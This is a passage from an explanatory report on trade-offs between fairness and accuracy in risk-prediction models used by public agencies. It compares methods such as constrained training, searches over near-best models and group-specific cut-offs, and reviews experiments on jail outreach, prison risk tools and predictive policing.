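3. Retrain with the new weights, and stop when neither a different model nor a different price would change the total by more than a small amount.

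Agarwal and colleagues treat the trade-off as a game between two players. One picks models to minimize the sum of prediction error and penalties for exceeding the limit on racial disparity, and the other sets the penalties to maximize that sum. The result is a mixture of the models trained along the way, and the agency draws one at random to make each prediction. The mixture has the lowest error that the chosen type of model can reach within the limit, apart from sampling error, which is larger for small groups.

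A public agency may not want to explain to a defendant that a random draw decided which model applied. It can instead train a model at each of several penalty levels for exceeding the fairness limit and pick the one it prefers. That model may be slightly less accurate or slightly exceed the limit. This is practical with two groups, but four groups and error-rate balance require varying six penalties at once, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

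The method works for selection rates, recall and false positive rates, but not for precision or calibration. Those two are calculated among the people who receive a given prediction, and that group changes with the model.

Race has to be in the training records, but the finished model does not need it as an input. This suits an agency that is not allowed to, or does not want to, consider race in individual decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that such a model still treats groups differently, but indirectly, through inputs that correlate with race. Suppose many members of group B live in one part of the county. A model that does not use group membership may raise B's recall by giving extra points to everyone in that area. Members of A who live there gain, and members of B who live elsewhere may lose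 their places to residents of that area with equal or lower risk. Lipton and colleagues find that this generally sacrifices more accuracy for a given reduction in disparity than using group membership openly.

### Penalties and tolerances

A simpler approach is to set the trade-off in advance and train once. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe a version for logistic regression that adds a penalty to the usual loss, based on the difference between the two groups' average scores. The agency decides how much accuracy it would give up to reduce the disparity by one unit, and accepts the gap that results. It could instead use a constraint, which sets the largest acceptable gap, and accept the resulting loss of accuracy. Officials will probably find it easier to debate an acceptable gap than the weight of a penalty in the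 training loss, though a strict limit can greatly reduce accuracy.

Wu and colleagues propose a constraint with a tolerance. If $FN_i$ is the false negative rate in group $i$, $W_i$ is the group's share of the population and $\alpha$ is the cost of a false negative, the problem is

$$\min \sum_i \alpha\,FN_i\,W_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad |FN_i-FN_j|\le\tau\ \text{ for every pair of groups.}$$

They suggest a tolerance τ of, for example, five percentage points. A tolerance makes a solution easier to find than exact equality does, and allows greater accuracy. As written, though, the formula counts only false negatives, so a model that flags everyone would score perfectly. The formula makes sense if the agency has a fixed number of places, or if the formula includes a penalty for false positives, as in the standard version that Wu and colleagues start from.

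They also raise an objection to their own proposal. Designers usually know which group an unconstrained model disadvantages, so in practice a five-point tolerance allows a five-point gap against that group. In the county, where recall is eight points higher for A, the constrained model would probably leave it five points higher.

How the tolerance should be stated also depends on the size of the programme. Los Angeles had 150 places for more than 18,000 people who would return, so no group's recall was above 0.81%. The groups' false negative rates were therefore within one percentage point of one another, and the list would have passed a five-point test even though Hispanic people were considerably under-represented on it. A small programme should therefore state its tolerance as a ratio of recalls.

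### When the agency takes the top k

Constrained training has another problem when places are limited. The constraint usually applies to the people above a built-in cut-off, such as a score of 0.5, but an agency with few places uses a much higher cut-off, where nothing keeps the groups equal. Lamba and colleagues give this as the reason constrained training did little to reduce disparities in the four policy problems they studied.

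Suppose the county trains a model under a constraint of equal recall. With a cutoff score of 0.5, the model flags 100 of the 200 people in each group who will return, so recall is 50% in both. But the county has only 100 places, and members of A have more of the very high scores. The top 100 could still contain 46 people from A who will return and 30 from B, the same gap as before.

Some software makes this harder by giving only a yes or no for each person. The county would then have to draw its 100 names at random from everyone flagged. If the model flagged 300 people and 200 of them would return, precision would fall from 76% to about 67%.

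The obvious remedy is to apply the constraint to the top k itself, but this is a difficult optimisation problem. A small change in the model can push several people above or below the cut-off at once, so the disparity changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient to training methods that improve a model in small steps. As of 2021, Lamba and colleagues knew of no method that applied the constraint this way.

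*Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2025) covers the narrower case where scores are weighted sums of a few attributes. For example, a college ranks applicants by school grades and test scores, weighted equally, and admits the top 500. The list contains 150 women, and the college wants at least 200. An algorithm searches for weights between 0.45 and 0.55 that produce such a list, and might find that 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for test scores is enough. If no weights in that range work, the college has to decide whether it can justify a wider range. *Generalizing Fair Top-$k$ Selection* (2026) extends the problem to several groups, and gives an example in which a small change of weights meets a target for women but not one for race.

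The search is NP-hard when there are many attributes, so no known method is fast in every case, but Cai gives algorithms that are fast enough on real data. The college applies the same formula to everyone and uses group membership only when it sets the weights.

The limitation for public agencies is that the constraint is based on each group's share of the population. In the county, B already has more places than its population share would give it, so such a rule would move about seven places from B to A and widen the gap in recall.

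### Choosing among trained candidates

Agencies that build their own models usually train many candidates, so they can address disparities when they choose one. Model 1 below is the model from the running example, and the other candidates for the county are invented. Each model selects 100 people.

| Candidate | Precision | Recall in A | Recall in B | Ratio of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 76% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 1.53 |
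| Model 2 | 75% | 21.0% | 16.5% | 1.27 |
| Model 3 | 72% | 18.5% | 17.5% | 1.06 |
| Model 4 | 66% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 1.00 |

The county can cap the disparity and choose the most accurate model under the cap. With a cap of 1.3 on the ratio of recalls, it would choose model 2, and with a cap of 1.1, it would choose model 3. Or it can set the largest loss of precision it will accept and choose the least disparate model within that limit. A limit of two points leads to model 2, and a limit of five points leads to model 3. The county picks from the same frontier under both rules, so the choice between them depends mostly on whether officials find it easier to agree on an acceptable disparity or an acceptable loss of precision.

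Lamba and colleagues tried eight levels of each rule, with caps ranging from a ratio of 5 down to exact equality. When no candidate met the cap, they took the one closest to it, so the chosen model's disparity could exceed the cap. An accuracy allowance always leaves at least the most accurate model to choose, but it does not guarantee a small disparity.

Both rules only choose among existing models and don't make any of them fairer, so an agency can't get high precision and similar recalls unless it has already trained a model with both. Lamba and colleagues describe the approach as partly a matter of luck, and found that it often gave up a lot of precision. Much better trade-offs may also be possible than an agency's candidates show, so a steep trade-off in a table like the one above could mean only that the agency trained too few kinds of model.

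### Searching the near-best models

Model multiplicity gives some reason to expect that better candidate models exist. It arises partly because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records go into the training sample and the order in which the software processes them. A small programme also allows many equally accurate selections. The county has 100 places and 400 people who will return, so a very large number of different lists contain 76 correct names, and they divide those names between A and B in different ways.

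Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ask how accurate a model must be before equalising selection rates必 reduces accuracy. A perfect model for the county, with unlimited places, would flag 20% of A and 40% of B. Equalising those rates with the least loss of accuracy would mean wrongly flagging 200 people in A, which keeps recall at 100% and raises the false positive rate to 18%. If the county measures accuracy as recall minus the false positive rate, this rule scores 0.82. Any model that scores below 0.82 therefore has an alternative with equal selection rates that is at least as accurate. There is no such limit for equal recall in a programme with 100 places, because a county that knew the outcomes could give 50 places to future returners in each group.

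Real agencies do not know the outcomes, and Laufer and colleagues warn that a rule can exist in theory even if nobody could learn it from the records. Their result refutes the argument that different base rates alone make a trade-off unavoidable at ordinary levels of accuracy. It is compatible with the theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, which takes the information in the records as given.

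The simplest way to search is to retrain the same kind of model many times and keep the one with the smallest disparity. But measured disparities vary by chance, so the smallest of 100 measurements is partly due to luck, and the chosen model will tend to show a larger disparity on new people. Laufer and colleagues therefore divided a standard census dataset for predicting income into three parts. They trained up to 100 random forests on resampled versions of one part, chose the least disparate on another, and measured the chosen model on the last. Its disparity still fell on average as the number of models grew, with no loss of accuracy in this case. But the more models they trained, the less likely they were to have picked the one that was truly best.

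Finding the least disparate model is also NP-hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that an agency with full information about its population could find a very close approximation in reasonable time, so computational difficulty is a weak excuse for not looking for a less disparate model.

An agency searching for a less discriminatory model also needs to know when to stop training new ones. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of training one more model with the reduction in disparity it is likely to bring. Suppose each retraining costs $50 and the agency values a reduction of one percentage point at $5,000. It should stop when the expected reduction from another model falls below 0.01 points. The agency can't know this expected reduction exactly, but it can use the paper's method to calculate an upper bound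 from the models trained so far. The bound holds with high probability whenever the agency stops, so the agency can show it to a court or an auditor as evidence that it searched long enough.

In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than 10. Trying retraining therefore takes little effort, but the gains soon run out. The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so an agency cannot use it to estimate the gain from better data, other inputs or a different label.

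### A direct search, and outcomes that nobody recorded

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* replaces repeated sampling with a direct search, called FaiRS. It begins with a benchmark, such as the model an agency already uses, and defines the set of good models as all those whose loss is at most a fraction δ above the benchmark's. It then solves

$$\min_f\ \big|\text{disparity}(f)\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}(f)\le(1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\text{benchmark}).$$

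FaiRS applies an accuracy allowance to every model of a given type, including those that nobody has trained yet. It uses the same repeated reweighting as the method of Agarwal and colleagues, but penalizes excess loss rather than disparity. Like that method, it produces a mixture of models, which a further step reduces to at most two. FaiRS needs only the benchmark's average loss, so an agency can use it to check a vendor's tool without seeing how the tool works.

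Searching in both directions finds the smallest and largest disparity that a good model could have. For COMPAS, the good models were logistic regressions on age and number of prior offences with a loss within 1% of COMPAS's. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS's average prediction was 0.174 higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Among the good models, this gap ranged from 0.044 to 0.117. COMPAS's disparity was therefore largely avoidable, since even the most disparate of these simple models had a smaller one. But none eliminated the gap, which suggests that removing the last 0.044 would mean losing some accuracy. The data excluded defendants who stayed in jail, and the audit did not correct for this.

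FaiRS can also handle selective labels, where the agency knows the outcomes of only some people, such as released defendants. The agency fits a model of the outcome to those people, uses it to estimate the probability of the outcome for everyone else, and runs the search on the completed data. In one variant, it also replaces the recorded outcomes with estimated probabilities.

This assumes that every kind of person had some chance of release, since otherwise there would be no released people of that kind to learn from. It also assumes that released and detained people with the same records are equally risky. The second assumption fails if judges respond to something that is not in the records, such as a threat made in court, because the detained are then riskier than released people with the same records.

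In a test on 7,414 Australian loan applications, looking only at funded applicants understated disparities for every model, so some correction is needed. The test could not measure how much harm would result if the second assumption failed, because the researchers simulated the lending decisions and defaults in a way that made it true. An agency whose staff rely on unrecorded information has better grounds for using the New York approach, which relies on differences in leniency between judges.

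FaiRS measures loss and disparity over everyone's scores, so it has the same weakness with top-k selection as constrained training. A model with similar average scores for groups A and B can still have very unequal recall for the two groups when it selects the top 100 people.

### Different numbers of places for each group

The last family of methods leaves the model alone and changes the cut-offs. Rodolfa and colleagues published the procedure they used in Los Angeles, which finds how many places each group should have if recall is to be equal:

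1. Take the most recent period for which outcomes are known, and count the people in each group who had the outcome.
2. Rank the people in each group by score, breaking ties at random.
3. Go down each group's ranking and note, at every person, the recall the group would have if selection stopped there.
4. Merge the rankings in order of these recall figures, and go down the merged list until all the places are full.
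5. Count how many people on the merged list come from each group. In the next round, give each group that number of places and fill them with its highest scorers.

The procedure works because recall can only rise or stay the same as a list gets longer, so the groups have equal recall and every place is filled at only one point. It also works for false positive rates, but not for precision, which can go up or down with each added name. The agency carries forward numbers of places instead of cut-off scores because scores drift, so last year's cut-offs might select 80 people or 130.

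Suppose the procedure moves 12 of the county's places from A to B. The 12 lowest-scoring people selected from A leave the list, and the next 12 from B join it. The effect on precision depends on how many people in each set of 12 will return to jail.

| | Original list | 8 lost, 8 gained | 9 lost, 7 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for A and B | 60 and 40 | 48 and 52 | 48 and 52 |
| Correct selections in A and B | 46 and 30 | 38 and 38 | 37 and 37 |
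| Precision | 76% | 76% | 74% |
| Recall in A and B | 23% and 15% | 19% and 19% | 18.5% and 18.5% |
| False positive rate in A and B | 1.8% and 3.3% | 1.3% and 4.7% | 1.4% and 5.0% |

If 8 of the 12 people who leave would have returned, and so would 8 of the 12 who join, the list is exactly as precise as before and recall is 19% in both groups. If the numbers are 9 and 7, precision falls by two points. In general, if an agency with $k$ places moves $m$ of them from A to B, the change in precision is

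$$\frac{m}{k}\,\big(q_B-q_A\big),$$

where $q_A$ is the share with the outcome among the people who leave the list and $q_B$ is the share among those who join it. In the more expensive case this is 12/100 × (58% − 75%), or −2 points.

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on hit rates near the cut-off, and a group's base rate or overall precision can be a poor guide to these. As with the detention thresholds, if scores mean the same thing in both groups, the first few swaps reduce accuracy very little and later ones reduce it more. Lamba and colleagues suggest that equal recall required little loss of accuracy in their four problems because needs far exceeded places, leaving many high-risk people just below the cut-off. An agency can check this before it decides by counting how many people on either side of its cut-off had the outcome in past data.

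As recall becomes equal, the false positive rates in the table move further apart. The rate in B rises from 3.3% to 4.7% or 5.0%, while the rate in A falls. This hardly matters for outreach, but if a court used the same adjusted list to detain people, the adjustment would worsen the existing unfairness to B. The right adjustment for a court would probably take places on the list from B.

### Other targets, and larger programmes

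If a programme works equally well for everyone, equal recall reduces returns to jail by the same proportion in each group, so a group that started with twice the other's rate still has twice the rate afterwards. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore gave the Los Angeles office a second option, which set recall in proportion to each group's base rate. In the county, where B's base rate is double A's, recall would also be twice as high in B. If the total number of correct selections stayed at 76, recall would be about 13% in A and 25% in B.

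In Los Angeles, equal recall and proportional recall both gave Hispanic residents many more places than the original list did. Equal recall left Black residents with fewer places than before, while proportional recall left them with a similar number. Both options reduced precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct selections in 150 to 106.

An agency that can find more money can add places without taking any from others. Los Angeles could have kept the original 150 people and added others until the under-represented groups caught up, which would have taken 218 places for equal recall and 228 for proportional recall. The county would have to find 16 more people in B who will return in order to match A's recall of 23%. If two in three of the people it added were correct selections, it would need 24 extra places. The added places require more staff time, which a city council can budget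 for.

### Objections to separate cut-offs

Group-specific thresholds require knowing each person's race at the moment of decision, and they treat people with the same score differently because of their race. Whether the law allows this is a separate question. On fairness, Rodolfa and colleagues reply that choosing a less accurate but more equitable model does the same thing less visibly. Someone the more accurate model would have selected loses a place because the agency chose not to use information it had about that person's risk.

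Setting separate cut-offs for each racial group and switching to a different model can take places away from different people. With separate cut-offs, the people who lose their places are the lowest-scoring of those selected from the group whose cut-off rises, and the order within each group stays the same. Switching models can reorder everyone, and may drop someone at very high risk from either group. This difference favours separate cut-offs, at least for anyone who trusts the scores. People who object to racial classification in itself will still prefer switching models.

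Agarwal and colleagues point out that adjusting cut-offs after training does not always produce the most accurate fair rule, whereas their method does within the type of model it uses. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, respond that if a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of risk, separate cut-offs on those scores are close to the best rule with equal error rates. Counterexamples exist, but in their large comparison no constrained or adjusted training method did better than separate cut-offs on the most accurate model. They also provide a way to choose cut-offs that lets an agency tolerate a limited difference in error rates between groups instead of requiring exact equality.

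The two claims are compatible, because the best rule of one type can still perform worse than a rule of another type that uses more information, such as each person's race. For an agency that is allowed to use race in its decisions, Cruz and Hardt make a good case for training the most accurate model it can and adjusting afterwards. But they studied cut-offs without a fixed number of places, so using this approach for top-k selection needs support from other evidence.

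Separate cut-offs have practical weaknesses too. The number of places for each group is based on past outcomes, so if the groups' base rates or the model's accuracy change, the groups' recall will diverge again. The problem is worse for small groups, because a few cases can change their measured recall a great deal. The procedure also needs outcomes for everyone in the last period, but a court lacks them for people it detained. The agency must also decide how to treat people whose race it has not recorded, a group that was under-represented on the original Los Angeles list.

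### The methods side by side

| Method | When it acts | Race needed for today's decisions? | Fit with top-k selection | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or penalty in training | While the model is learning | No, only in training records | Poor, unless the constraint applies to the top k itself | Groups are equal at the built-in cut-off but not at the one the agency uses |
| Disparity cap or accuracy allowance | When choosing among trained candidates | No, only in test records | Good, if the agency measures precision and recall among the top k | No candidate is both accurate and equitable |
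| Retraining and keeping the least disparate model | After repeated training runs | No, only in the records used for selection and testing | Good, with the same measures | The winner owes part of its low disparity to chance, and gains soon run out |
| FaiRS | During a search over all near-best models of one type | No, only in the records used for the search | Poor, because it averages over everyone's scores | Unrecorded reasons for past decisions distort the estimated outcomes |
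| Separate cut-offs or numbers of places | After scoring | Yes | Good, and the total number of places stays fixed | Recall drifts apart when conditions change, or the law forbids the method |

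## Experiments on agencies' past records

Researchers can use an agency's past records to estimate how adjusting for equity affects a model's precision. They draw up the list that the model would have produced and a second list adjusted for equity, then compare the precision of the two. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) did this for four programmes in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Equalising recall changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the programmes.

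### Equal recall in four programmes

Three of the programmes belonged to public agencies that worked with the researchers. The fourth was a hypothetical service for DonorsChoose, a US charity whose website lets teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. The service would help 1,000 struggling appeals in each two-month period. The researchers included it because the data are public, so other people can repeat the analysis.

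| | Johnson County, Kansas | San Jose, California | El Salvador | DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Mental-health outreach | Housing inspections | Support for pupils | Help with funding appeals |
| Predicted outcome | Jail booking within 12 months | Serious violation within a year | Pupil does not return next year | Appeal not fully funded within 4 months |
| Places | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
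| Base rate | 12% | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Groups differ by | Race | Neighbourhood income | Age for grade | School poverty |
| Test periods | 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| p-value for the change in precision | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The researchers compared racial groups only in Johnson County, Kansas, so the direct evidence on racial equity comes from that county alone. In San Jose they compared neighbourhoods with median incomes above and below $55,000, in El Salvador they compared pupils who were much older than their classmates with the rest, and for DonorsChoose they compared schools with more and fewer poor pupils. These three settings are still useful evidence on how much precision an agency loses when it moves places between groups.

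The researchers used the procedure from Los Angeles, which gives each group its own number of places. For each test, they used three successive dates. They trained candidate models on the first, and used the second to choose a model and work out how many places each group needed for equal recall. They then retrained the model, applied the same numbers of places at the third date, and counted the results. The test is realistic because an agency also has to use earlier outcomes to set this year's places.

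Before the adjustment, recall was unequal in all four programmes. It was about 50% higher for white people than for others in Johnson County, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The size of the original gaps is somewhat uncertain, because Lamba and colleagues studied the same four problems and put the initial disparities at 30 to 100%. The adjustment removed most or all of the disparity. Precision changed by at most one point in any programme, which amounts to five people on a list of 500 or 100 pupils on a list of 10,000.

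The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the adjustment had no effect on precision. None is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that alone would be weak evidence that the adjustment doesn't reduce precision, since a test with five to ten periods can easily miss a small loss. The small size of the measured changes is more convincing evidence.

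The Johnson County results are the most detailed. In one test, the researchers adjusted every candidate model, including those that performed poorly. Precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points (standard deviation 0.87), or less than one person in 500. Every candidate had a substantial disparity before the adjustment, so the county could not have found a fair model among them. Over the ten test periods, recall was 40 to 100% higher for white people than for Black people before the adjustment and about equal for the two groups after it. The results for Hispanic people were similar on average but varied more, because they made up only about 11% of each cohort.

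The model's precision was nearly five times the base rate and 12% higher than if the county had ranked people by their jail bookings in the previous year, a gain of roughly six percentage points. The county therefore gained far more precision by using a model than it would have lost by equalising recall.

The same procedure led to a two-point loss in Los Angeles, so a change of less than one point is not guaranteed. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two conditions under which the loss could be larger but did not establish either.

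A programme with many places relative to need takes more swaps to close the same gap, because its cut-off lies further down the ranking, where fewer people have the outcome. Suppose an agency has to find eight more people in group B who will return to jail. If two in three of the next people on B's list will return, it needs 12 places, but if only one in four will, it needs 32. All four programmes studied had few places relative to need. In El Salvador, about 75,000 of the 300,000 pupils in a typical year would leave school, and the programme could support 10,000. The researchers varied the number of places in Johnson County and found almost no effect on precision, but this does not show what would happen in a programme that could reach most of the people in need.

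The other condition is that the records are much less informative about one group. The initial gap is then likely to be larger, and the agency has to accept more wrong selections from that group to close it. Liang and colleagues call this situation group-skewed.

### The same records with other methods

The small loss depended on the method. The same three researchers (Lamba and colleagues) tried several other methods on these problems, and only those that gave each group its own number of places worked every time.

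Leaving out the group attribute made the model slightly less fair in Johnson County and changed nothing in San Jose. It reduced but did not eliminate the disparity in the two education problems, and in El Salvador it also lowered precision somewhat. Resampling duplicates or drops training records to change the balance of groups or outcomes that the model learns from. Many of its six versions helped in the education problems, but none produced fair results in Johnson County or San Jose. One version left the DonorsChoose list with no appeals from the protected group. Constrained training narrowed the gaps slightly in three settings but widened the one in El Salvador.

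Choosing among existing candidate models sacrificed the most precision of any method. For DonorsChoose, the researchers could eliminate the disparity this way, but only by giving up nearly half of the precision. In Johnson County, they gave up a large amount of precision and still had an average recall ratio of 1.27. In San Jose, the method did not reduce the gap at all, regardless of the cap they set on disparity or how much accuracy they were willing to lose.

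The two papers are consistent despite their different results. Moving places exchanges only people near the cut-off, while switching to another candidate model changes the whole ranking, and the researchers had only a limited set of models to switch to. Depending on the method, officials using the same DonorsChoose data could conclude that equity requires giving up half of a programme's precision or almost none of it.

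An agency that is not allowed to use a person's race when it selects people cannot use the methods that worked, and each of the other methods failed in at least one setting. The 2020 result therefore does not show that such an agency can achieve equal recall with little loss of accuracy.

Giving each group its own model as well as separate places brought no further benefit. The researchers tried choosing the best model for each group, and training each group's model only on that group's records. Neither clearly improved precision. In San Jose, which had by far the fewest records, training separate models lowered precision and reversed the disparity. This approach is risky for small groups because a model can look excellent on a few past cases by chance.

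The two papers share authors, data and the successful method, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one. The large comparison by Cruz and Hardt gives some independent support, but not for programmes with a fixed number of places.

A later project that included two of the same researchers found a racial disparity in the opposite direction. In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, Vajiac and colleagues (2024) built models to help Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, give rental assistance to the people facing eviction who were most likely to become homeless. On past records, the models did at least 20% better than simpler ways of setting priorities and had higher recall for Black residents than for white residents.

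Making recall strictly equal would therefore have moved places from Black to white residents. An official who wants to offset long-standing disadvantage might leave the gap alone, while one who thinks people with equal need should have an equal chance of help would want to close it. They would disagree even if closing the gap did not reduce precision. An agency should check which group a disparity favours before it applies a correction.

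### A fairer prison tool with more false alarms

The experiments above cover four programmes that offer help or protection, and they measure equity by recall. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that can keep people in prison longer. Prisons in Catalonia have used it since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and its ratings inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. The study compares groups by age, sex and nationality. It has no data on race, and the closest substitute is the gap between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

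RisCanvi predicts whether a person will return to prison within five years for a crime committed after release. Establishing this from court records by hand is slow, because some people return for offences they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo first worked with researchers from the Catalan justice department to write rules that reproduced the official labels. They used these rules to label 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

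The new models add up points for items on a prisoner's record, and progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score. Singh and Castillo began with the most accurate model they could find, then searched for models that were almost as accurate but had smaller gaps in error rates, which produced 78 models. Their final rule gives each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78, on the principle that doubt should favour the prisoner. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70% of the people in the test, so the rule mainly affects borderline cases.

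| Results for people released in 2019 | RisCanvi | Point system before the search | Lowest score from 78 fairer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Largest gap between groups in false negative rate | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Largest gap between groups in false positive rate | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |

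The final rule is as accurate as RisCanvi and has much smaller gaps, but it makes different mistakes. It misses about 290 fewer of the people who reoffended and wrongly flags about 300 more of those who did not.

Under the new rule, prisoners who would stay out of trouble are at least twice as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk as under RisCanvi, whichever group they belong to. RisCanvi's average false positive rate is 5.2%, so at least one group's rate must be at or below that. The largest gap between groups is 7.5 points, so no group's rate can be above 12.7%. Under the new rule, no group's rate can be below 27.3%. Comparing only the gaps between groups would not reveal this increase.

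Catalonia may still prefer the new rule, since a tool that misses 84% of the people who reoffend gives staff little warning. But part of the difference probably comes from each tool's cutoff between high and low risk, which the justice department could move without changing the model. Comparing the tools at the same overall false positive rate would better show what the fairer models contribute.

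The half-point gap also looks partly due to chance. On the training data, the same rule had a gap of 14.2 points in false positive rates. Women made up less than 4% of all releases, so the 2019 test probably included only about 70 of them, and one more false alarm would raise the rate for women by two points or more. The evidence that RisCanvi could be improved a lot is stronger, because two quite different kinds of model trained on the new labels both missed far fewer reoffenders.

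### Whether a loss of accuracy is a loss of safety

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used the COMPAS data to train a series of models under increasingly strict limits on the difference between the shares of Black and other defendants rated high-risk. Under the strictest limits, the shares were almost equal, and accuracy was 31% lower for Black defendants and 4.5% lower for others than with no limit. The researchers argue that biased arrest data make fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than it does.

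These percentages measure how far the fairer model departs from COMPAS, because the models were trained to reproduce COMPAS's own high or low ratings. For a more useful comparison, the researchers checked the models at the two ends of the series against records of who was arrested again within two years, which is how these data define reoffending.

| Number of errors | Black defendants, no limit | Black defendants, equal shares | Other defendants, no limit | Other defendants, equal shares |
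|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk but not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Rated low-risk but rearrested | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| All errors | 170 | 252 | 151 | 172 |

High-risk ratings for people who were not rearrested almost disappeared, but many more people who were later rearrested got a low rating. Total errors rose by 48% for Black defendants and 14% for others. The model seems to have equalised the shares mostly by rating very few people as high-risk.

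Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give two reasons why the extra errors may not make the public less safe. First, the records count arrests for minor offences, such as drug possession, although a court deciding on release cares mainly about violent crime. Second, arrests are racially biased. If the constraint corrects the ratings by no more than that bias, they argue, it does not reduce public safety.

The first reason is good. The fairer model gave low ratings to 190 more people who were later rearrested, and a court might not regret releasing many of them. The second reason is weaker. If police overlook more offences by white people, the records leave out white offenders and the comparison between the groups is unfair, which is a reason to adjust it. But unless their arrests were wrongful, this does not mean that the Black people who were rearrested had done nothing.

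These figures also don't establish how many extra errors equity requires, because they compare only the two ends of the series. A model in between might remove much of the gap with fewer extra errors. The 7% rise in violent crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated for the same county is more informative, because it counts only violent offences and is based on the rule that meets the constraint with the smallest loss, although it still relies on arrest data.

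The study also found that ordinary training can widen a disparity. COMPAS was 2.07 times as likely to rate Black defendants high-risk as other defendants, and a standard model trained on its ratings was 2.66 times as likely. This can happen whenever a model turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. If 60% of the people with a certain kind of record have a high rating, a model that gives the most likely answer will rate all of them high. A group with many such records then gets more high ratings than it had in the data.

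In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2020) address distrust of the records differently. Using data on 300,000 offenders, they trained a model only on white offenders, then used it to score both Black and white offenders. The model therefore scores everyone as if they were white, and unfair police treatment of Black people after release cannot affect what it learns.

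Training on white offenders can only be a partial remedy under Arnold and colleagues' formula, because it changes the weights on the inputs but not the racial differences in the inputs. In the earlier example, Black defendants had half a conviction more on average, which raised their average score by two points at four points per conviction. If a model trained on white offenders gave each conviction three points, the gap would still be 1.5 points.

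Berk and Elzarka recognise that the two groups' records can differ and provide further adjustments for this. Their stated aim is a tool that critics would accept, whether or not the criticisms are correct. The approach may reduce accuracy for Black offenders where patterns in their records differ from those in white offenders' records. We cannot use arrest data to determine how much of that loss matters, because the critics distrust the arrests against which the predictions would be tested.

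### Policing models that create their own data

In all the experiments described so far, the model's predictions had no effect on the records. Police software does affect them, because officers find more crime where the software sends them, and those crimes become data for the next prediction. Semsar, Waters and colleagues simulated this process with crime records from Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026).

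Researchers compared PredPol, a predictive policing system, with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where crimes have clustered. PredPol gives more weight to recent crimes, on the theory that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while. The researchers tested two versions of the hot-spot method, one using the past month's crimes and the other using a year or more of crimes.

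The simulation ran for 300 days from January 2019. Each day, a system assigned either 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods, and each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood. The next day's predictions used the detected crimes and, in half of the settings, a random 40% of all crimes to represent reports from the public. The researchers ran every system with all crimes and again with aggravated assaults only, which made eight settings, and averaged 20 runs of each.

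PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gap in six of them. The researchers measured this gap by comparing a neighbourhood's share of officers with its share of crime. Across all systems and settings, they found no correlation between accuracy and racial fairness.

The simulation compared different systems, and one system can be better than another on both accuracy and equity. It did not adjust any of them for equity, so the finding does not show that a police department could narrow the gap within a given system without losing accuracy. Semsar and colleagues cite earlier work by Mohler and colleagues, who added a penalty for unequal treatment to a policing model and found that it became less accurate. Both results could hold for the same department, which might improve on both measures by replacing hot-spot policing with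 PredPol and then face a trade-off if it tried to make PredPol fairer.

Accuracy tended to be higher when a system spread officers more evenly across neighbourhoods, but this could result from the simulation's assumptions. In the simulation, the first officer in a neighbourhood detects half of its crimes on average, and a second detects only another quarter. Spreading officers out therefore tends to raise the number of crimes detected, regardless of how good the predictions are.

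With feedback, PredPol increasingly concentrated officers in certain neighbourhoods in all eight settings, and on most measures its bias grew faster than that of the hot-spot methods. By the last day, the hot-spot method with the longer history was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. An agency might therefore choose a different system after a year of testing than after a single day.

The choice of crimes also affected which neighbourhoods got more police. PredPol increasingly directed officers to Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, predictive policing concentrated officers in minority neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias may depend on the city and the offence.

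The Baltimore results rest on the strong assumptions that recorded crimes are all the crimes that happened, that every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate, and that police presence does not deter crime. If residents of some neighbourhoods report a smaller share of crimes, the simulation starts from biased data. It is better evidence of how the systems react to feedback than of how fair they would be if used in Baltimore.

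### What past records cannot show

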